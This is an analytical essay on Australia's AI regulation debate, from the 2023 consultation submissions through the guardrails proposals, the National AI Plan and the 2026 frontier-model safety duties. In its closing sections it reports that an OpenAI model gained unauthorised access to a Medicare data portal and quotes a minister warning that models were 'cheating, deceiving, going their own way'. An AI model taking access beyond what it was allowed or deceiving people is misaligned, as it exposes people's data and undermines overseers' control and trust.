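Insurtech Australia argued that industry has "the most informed view" of how to regulate AI in each sector. It suggested voluntary codes that would bind the companies that joined. Such codes would use industry's knowledge, but the companies with the most to hide could stay out, as Telegram had. The Consumer Policy Research Centre objected more broadly to letting businesses act "as both player and referee".

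The UNSW researchers proposed a compromise in which companies, regulators and other groups would write the codes together, and the codes would be compulsory from the start. Regulators would learn from industry, and no company could avoid the rules by declining to sign.

Even some large technology companies accepted more than voluntary rules. HSF Kramer reported that OpenAI encouraged voluntary commitments while governments prepared regulation, but also recommended registration and licensing for future foundation models. Licensing can protect the public, but also shield established companies from smaller competitors. National Australia Bank supported AI-specific rules only where existing law left a material risk uncovered.

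Both sides claimed to be defending innovation. Insurtech Australia feared that small companies, where much innovation begins, would lack the staff to comply with a general scheme. Reset.Tech Australia replied that clear rules give companies certainty and that co-regulation is expensive too, because someone has to draft the codes and consult the public. Small companies then depend on large international platforms to lead the process. Neither group measured these costs, but Reset.Tech Australia did show that self-regulation also costs money.

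### What to ban, and who should decide

Electronic Frontiers Australia (2023), a digital rights group, and Reset.Tech Australia both wanted to add an "unacceptable risk" level, which the department's draft scheme lacked. Reset.Tech Australia also proposed that a model could count as unacceptable or high-risk by default if its developer couldn't show consent for the training data or pass a test of fair and reasonable use. The proposal could affect far more AI than a ban on social scoring would, because developers commonly train large language models on text from the internet without asking the people who wrote it.

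Greenleaf and colleagues would restrict uses of AI and put conditions on the underlying technology, but would not stop research. Scientists could still study facial recognition, for example, even if the law prohibited its use at public events or in shops. Insurtech Australia agreed that bans should cover applications, not technologies.

The association did not apply its principle consistently. In answer to question 10, on what to ban, it supported an approach similar to Europe's, which included a ban on social scoring. In answer to question 12, on the effects of bans, it opposed complete bans on social scoring and facial recognition. It suggested that insurers might one day use social scores to judge a customer's risk, or facial recognition to read a customer's mood. The distinction between applications and technologies doesn't explain the inconsistency, because social scoring is an application.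 The submission is evidence of how support for a ban can weaken once a respondent thinks of a use in its own industry.

The UNSW researchers proposed banning AI as the primary decision-maker where a process would otherwise need careful human judgment and a mistake could cause serious harm or burden human rights. Their examples were lethal force by police or the military, and formal dispute resolution, which they said should remain with human judges and juries. Their proposal goes well beyond the three bans in the government's summary and includes military uses, which the discussion paper had left out.

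The ban's effect would depend largely on how "primary" is defined. A court could let software draft every judgment and have a judge approve each one in a minute. Weatherall and colleagues warned that human oversight is often more a symbol of good governance than a proven safeguard. A workable ban would therefore need to specify how much of the reasoning the person must do.

The Consumer Policy Research Centre asked for a regulator with the power to ban or pause harmful practices. Australia's financial and product safety regulators already had similar powers. The centre gave the example of facial recognition in Kmart, Bunnings and The Good Guys stores. With such a power, the privacy regulator could have restricted some uses immediately, while it investigated, instead of leaving Australians to rely on the companies' goodwill.

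Weatherall and colleagues thought a decision about the limits of technology needed a wider public conversation, like those Australia had held on cloning and gene editing. They found this kind of consultation too "technocratic" and wanted the people affected to take part. A regulator acting alone would be even more technocratic. But public deliberation is slow, and customers would keep walking past the cameras in the meantime. The two proposals are compatible if a regulator can pause a practice for a limited time and Parliament decides on any permanent ban.

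### Who sets the risk level

The government's "consensus" on a risk-based approach was loose. Respondents agreed that obligations should grow with risk but disagreed about who should judge that risk. Insurtech Australia, for example, rejected a general scheme of risk levels but still wanted stricter rules for riskier uses within each sector.

Reset.Tech Australia wanted regulators or legislators to write strict criteria, so that companies could not rate their own systems too low. The Consumer Policy Research Centre would let a business propose a rating, but a regulator would confirm it and could change it later. Insurtech Australia objected that fixed categories are hard to future-proof and can't account for context well enough.

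Weatherall and colleagues had an answer to both concerns. The law could name certain uses as high-risk by default, and an organisation could then choose a lower level if it kept a written assessment justifying the choice. For example, software that ranks job applicants would start at the high level, but a small employer whose manager reads every application could explain why it belongs at a lower one. A regulator could audit the explanation after a complaint instead of approving every rating in advance. This matters because Australian regulators were already short of resources, as the Consumer Policy Research Centre complained.

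Weatherall and colleagues also found faults in the safeguards attached to each level. The draft scheme did not require data quality, although bias often begins in the data, or notice to people for low-risk systems. They suggested that government agencies might do better with a test from freedom of information law, in which officials record how they weigh a decision's benefits against its harms. A risk assessment tends to take the proposed use for granted, whereas this test also requires officials to consider whether the promised benefits are real.

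Human oversight was popular, but respondents disagreed about its value. Google wanted a "human in the loop" for high-risk uses, according to HSF Kramer. Insurtech Australia accepted human oversight only as a short-term measure. Weatherall and colleagues thought it could help in the right circumstances but could also do harm. For example, a satellite that has to wait for a person's approval may fail to dodge a piece of debris. In the 2018 tax case *Pintarich*, the Federal Court held that a legal decision required a human mental process, which allowed the tax office to go back on what its computer had produced. The deeper fault in Robodebt was a policy that made people disprove their own debts, so a clerk who checked each letter under that policy would still have approved many unjust ones.

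Respondents also worried about general-purpose models. CSIRO thought a risk-based approach handles unexpected events well. Weatherall and colleagues doubted this for the largest models, because no single company in the supply chain has enough information to manage every risk. GAP, an advocacy group, asked the government to acknowledge that AI might cause a catastrophe or threaten human existence.

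Greenleaf and colleagues used Husic's words to advise Australia to be neither "an evangelist or a catastrophiser". They accepted that AI regulation was a global priority without endorsing a moratorium on research. Since nobody yet knew which dangers would grow, they proposed an independent board of up to ten members to watch for them and report every six months. Its term would be two or three years, which is short for a body meant to provide continuous oversight.

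## What governments did with the paper's questions, 2024 to 2026

Albanese's Labor government asked the paper's questions and stayed in office through all the later decisions, so each change in policy came from the same party. The changes are clearest on three questions: whether AI rules should be voluntary or mandatory, whether to ban any uses, and how to deal with general-purpose AI.

### The interim response of January 2024

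The Australian Government published its interim response to the 510 submissions on 17 January 2024. It concluded that existing laws probably did not do enough to prevent harm from AI before it occurred, and committed to considering mandatory safeguards for organisations that develop or deploy AI in "legitimate, high-risk settings".

The government promised only to consider rules, and it was slightly inconsistent about that. In one passage it said its immediate focus was on "what" mandatory safeguards were appropriate, and in a later passage on "whether" they were. It also left open whether it would introduce the safeguards by amending existing laws or passing a new act.

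The government's immediate steps were voluntary or advisory. The National AI Centre would write a voluntary AI Safety Standard with industry. The department would discuss voluntary labels and watermarks for AI-generated material, and a temporary expert group would advise on "guardrails", the government's word for required safeguards such as testing, transparency and accountability.

The government reported that some respondents wanted bans, but it neither proposed one nor promised to study one. This omission was easy because the government's scheme was for "legitimate" uses, and such a scheme never has to specify which uses are illegitimate.

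It said more about general-purpose AI and "frontier" models, the most capable ones. It said that specific obligations for them needed to be considered, and noted that companies can build overseas models into Australian applications. The actions it listed for these models were mostly diplomatic, such as carrying out the Bletchley Declaration, an agreement on AI safety that Australia had signed with the European Union and 27 other countries in November 2023.

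### Ten guardrails and three legal routes

In September 2024 the Department of Industry, Science and Resources published a proposals paper that was much firmer. It called the regulatory system "not fit for purpose" for the distinct risks of AI. Husic, in *Press conference on AI guardrails policy*, described the subject as one of the most complex policy challenges facing any government. Under the department's proposal, organisations that built or used high-risk AI would have to:

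1. publish an accountability process with clear roles for staff
2. identify risks and reduce them
3. secure the system and check the quality and origin of its data
4. test it before release and monitor it afterwards
5. make sure people can understand it and intervene
6. tell people when they are dealing with AI or when it informs a decision about them
7. give people a way to challenge the results
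8. share information with other organisations in the supply chain
9. keep records that outsiders can check
10. complete a conformity assessment, which certifies compliance with the guardrails, before release and periodically afterwards.

The department replaced the three risk levels of 2023 with two categories. A system was either high-risk, and subject to the guardrails, or not. To decide, an organisation would consider possible harm to human rights, health and safety, a person's legal position, groups, and society as a whole, along with how severe and extensive the harm would be. This last test included the likelihood of harm, which the department's 2023 draft scheme had left out.

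Software that scans CVs and judges whether an applicant is suitable moved from the middle level of the 2023 scheme to high-risk. The rules would probably still not cover software that fills in payroll forms from attendance data or unlocks a phone by recognising a face.

Organisations would still be the first to judge whether their own systems were high-risk. An employer that wrongly decided its hiring software was low-risk would not apply any of the ten guardrails, including the conformity assessment that might have exposed the mistake. The department also had not decided whether developers could do that assessment themselves.

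The department proposed applying the guardrails to every general-purpose AI model, because nobody can foresee all the uses. Its definition covered any model that people can use or adapt for a variety of purposes, which includes a small model on a laptop as well as the largest commercial ones. Yet it also described this category as "advanced, highly-capable" models. It asked whether a technical threshold would be better, such as the 10^25 or 10^26 training calculations that regulators elsewhere used. The second figure is ten times the first, so the choice could exempt many models. Developers of the most advanced models would also have to disclose their training runs to the government and test for dangerous abilities.

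In 2023 the department had asked about banning "applications or technologies". In one of the 16 questions, it now asked more narrowly whether the government should consider banning any high-risk "use cases", for example where the risk was unacceptable, and how to define them. It also listed prohibition among the possible preventative measures, and pointed to Europe's bans on exploitative AI and on deceptive techniques that impair people's decisions. But it still did not name any use that Australia should ban.

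The department offered three ways to write the guardrails into law. Under the first, each existing regulator would add them to its own rules, so a bank and a hospital might face different versions at different times. The second was a framework act that would set the definitions and guardrails once and leave enforcement to existing regulators. The third was an AI Act for the whole economy, with its own enforcement. The department acknowledged a weakness in relying on existing laws, many of which bind organisations that use AI but not those that develop it.

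### Husic's removal and the National AI Plan

The government had not legislated any of the three by the May 2025 election. Labor won, then dropped Husic from the ministry in what ABC News (2026) called a factional deal. His supporters thought he was being punished for speaking out on issues such as Gaza and AI policy, according to The Point's *Labor can't wait for an electoral collapse to find its courage* (2026), so AI was at most one reason among several. In his first major interview afterwards, Husic lamented the "timidity" of the government's first term, Riley reported in *Ed Husic*.

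The next month Husic publicly called for an AI Act to give people confidence in the technology, but doubted that it would arrive in that term of parliament. InnovationAus' *Treasury hard heads holding back tech sector* noted that his two-year consultation had yet to produce anything enforceable. This is a fair criticism of both Husic and his successors.

Tim Ayres took over the industry portfolio, and ministers began to describe different policies. Andrew Leigh, the minister responsible for productivity, favoured little intervention, while the treasurer, Jim Chalmers, wanted a "sensible middle path". Andrew Bragg, an opposition senator, said the government had "more positions than you can poke a stick at", according to *Labor under pressure on plans to regulate AI*.

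In August 2025 the Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser, advised in an interim report that laws specific to AI should be a last resort. It recommended that the government first look for gaps in existing law and, where possible, close them with rules that apply to any technology, pausing work on the mandatory guardrails in the meantime. By contrast, the department had treated the gaps as established a year earlier.

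*Division in Albanese's Caucus as Government Moves to Halt AI Legislation* then reported that Labor was moving away from new laws on the downsides of AI, citing four government sources, two of them ministers. Ayres was working on a lighter model that would mostly use existing regulation.

That model became the National AI Plan of December 2025, in which the government dropped the mandatory guardrails and treated existing laws as the best way to deal with AI risks. The plan's safety chapter, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*, still described the protections as "risk-based", but the term now meant that the government would respond to harms as they emerged, with "targeted laws where needed", instead of imposing graded obligations. Ministers could still ban a particular use, but without the general criteria that the 2023 paper had asked the public to suggest.

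For general-purpose AI, the government chose to do some testing itself instead of imposing duties on developers. In *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*, Ayres and Charlton gave the new institute the job of evaluating emerging capabilities and sharing information about them. ABC News reported in February 2026 that the government had scrapped the permanent advisory body Husic had promised in 2024.

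Existing regulators did act on AI in some sectors. In April 2026 the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, insurers and retirement funds, threatened enforcement against firms with poor AI controls. A review had found that firms were struggling to keep their security practices up to date and relied too much on outside AI vendors, according to Bloomberg Government's *Australia Regulator Threatens Enforcement for Poor AI Controls* (2026). This supports the government's case in sectors that already have a strong regulator. But although the authority can discipline a bank for depending on a vendor's model, it has no such power over the vendor.

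### Why Labor changed course

Husic gave his own explanation on the ABC's *Four Corners* in June 2026: "We blinked in the face of Donald Trump." Trump and Elon Musk were already attacking Australia over its social media laws, and Husic thought the government had decided to "duck that fight" on AI. He called the result a "180-degree turn" to a "hands-off approach". His planned act would have aimed to protect children, physical and mental health, civil liberties and judicial rights.

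Ayres denied that Trump had anything to do with it. He cited the law restricting social media for people under 16 as proof that Labor would regulate large technology companies. He thought existing laws gave enough protection if regulators enforced them properly, and doubted that an act written in 2026 would be "adequate to meet the challenges of 2027, let alone 2030".

The social media law fits both accounts. It shows that Labor was willing to confront the companies, and also why it might not have wanted to do so again. But Husic had left the ministry before the government dropped his plan, and the *Four Corners* report contains no document or second witness to support his charge. American pressure may have mattered, but domestic reasons are enough to explain the decision. The Productivity Commission had advised against AI laws, and Husic himself had complained in June 2025 about Treasury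 "hard heads" holding back technology policy.

Ayres's argument about speed is better than his argument about existing law. A detailed act can go out of date, though Parliament could pass a short one and let a regulator update the details. But the National AI Plan relied on Australia's "robust privacy protections". Ed Santow, a former human rights commissioner and co-author of the Human Technology Institute's 2023 submission, told *Four Corners* that privacy law was "dangerously out of date". If he is right, the government had chosen to depend on a law it still needed to fix.

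Husic criticised the government again in July, just before Albanese gave a major speech on AI. According to the headline of The Guardian's *Ed Husic tells Labor to get tougher on AI companies*, he said that letting AI companies regulate themselves was doomed. In the article's summary, he warns his colleagues to put stricter rules on large technology firms or be "doomed to failure". He was arguing for tougher rules before Albanese had delivered the speech, but SBS News' *Albanese reveals 'world-first' AI plan amid 'doomed to failure' call* (2026) put the same phrase in a headline about Albanese's plan, which makes it easy to think that Husic was condemning the plan.

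### The Australian Standards for AI

At the University of Sydney on 15 July 2026, Albanese promised a framework that would be "clear, consistent and mandatory", as Gadens' *Prime Minister announces national AI regulation* (2026) reported. A new Office of AI in his department would coordinate it. The government was preparing to legislate after all, seven months after the National AI Plan, and Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* was right to call this a pivot.

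The new rules, however, were mostly about subjects the 2023 consultation had not asked about. Albanese, Ayres and Charlton's official release, *AI in Australia's interests*, concentrated on large data centres, which would have to underwrite their own new power supply, pay the full cost of connecting to the grid and use water efficiently. The release also promised that artists would control whether companies trained AI on their work, which the consultation had not asked about either.

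Part of the reason was public distrust. Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for technology, argued in a speech that Australians suspected they were bearing the risks of AI while large foreign companies took the rewards. Charlton (2026) pointed to the backlash in the United States, where legislators in at least 11 states had introduced bills to pause or ban new data centres. Albanese rejected a pause for Australia, saying in remarks that ADM+S quoted that no government could "turn back the clock or press pause".

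In the week of Albanese's speech, Charlton also warned that powerful models were already "cheating, deceiving, going their own way". Weatherall (2026), in *Australia’s government has woken up to the risks of AI*, reported the warning and called for something more ambitious than a testing institute. But the July release contained no safety duties for the companies that build such models.

Soon afterwards the government set out separate safety priorities, which included two issues from 2023. According to Capital Brief's *Federal government unveils AI safety priorities*, Leigh would examine how consumer law could deal with AI risks, and the Attorney-General, Michelle Rowland, would develop a framework for automated decision-making in government agencies. The framework is the more direct response to Robodebt.

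### Duties for frontier companies

An OpenAI model gained unauthorised access to a Medicare data portal in June 2026, and the incident became public in September. On 10 November Albanese announced mandatory safety and security duties for frontier AI companies. In *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*, White described the duties as the government's response to the incident.

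There would be six duties, including assessing risks, securing models throughout development and deployment, reporting incidents quickly, allowing outsiders to evaluate models and disclosing safety frameworks. A new regulator would enforce them and could penalise companies, according to Business Standard's *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies* (2026). The duties would be part of the legislation for the Australian AI Standards, according to Telecompaper's *Australia plans AI safety regulator and mandatory incident reporting*.

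None of this was law by late November. The headline of Mills's article, *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers* (2026), implies that the duties were already binding, but Mills expects legislation in early 2027 and notes that the government had not yet specified the penalties. A parliamentary committee was also reviewing whether existing laws were adequate and was due to report on 30 November, according to Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026). The government announced its regulator before that report was due.

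In the November plan, the government decided between voluntary and mandatory rules for a handful of companies. It defines them as developers of the most technologically advanced models, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026). The government started from the capability of the model, whatever its users did with it, whereas in 2023 the department had started from how a system was used.

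Regulating large AI developers works better against some dangers than a scheme that rates planned uses. Such a scheme is of little help when a model breaks into a government portal, because nobody would have listed that as a planned use. The Gradient Institute had warned of this weakness in 2023. A small regulator can also supervise a few large developers far more easily than every employer, bank and clinic that uses AI.

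"Most advanced" is a relative standard, so unlike a fixed number of calculations, it keeps up with the technology. But a model that is dangerous today will still be dangerous when newer ones overtake it, and its developer might by then fall outside the definition. The bill will need to cover older models too.

The change also leaves out most of the people the 2023 paper was about. Suppose an employer buys specialised software that ranks job applicants, and the software unfairly marks down women. Under the 2024 proposals, both the developer and the employer would have had to follow the guardrails. Under the November plan, neither would have a new duty, because the developer doesn't build frontier models and the employer only uses AI. If the employer pasted the CVs into ChatGPT instead, OpenAI would have to secure and evaluate its model, but the employer would still have no new duty. A rejected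 applicant would have to rely on discrimination and privacy law, as in 2023.

In 2024 Parliament passed privacy law amendments that included a disclosure rule for automated decisions. The rule was already under discussion when Husic launched the paper, and it takes effect on 10 December 2026. It may let a job applicant find out that software took part in the decision, but it doesn't require the employer to test whether the software is fair.
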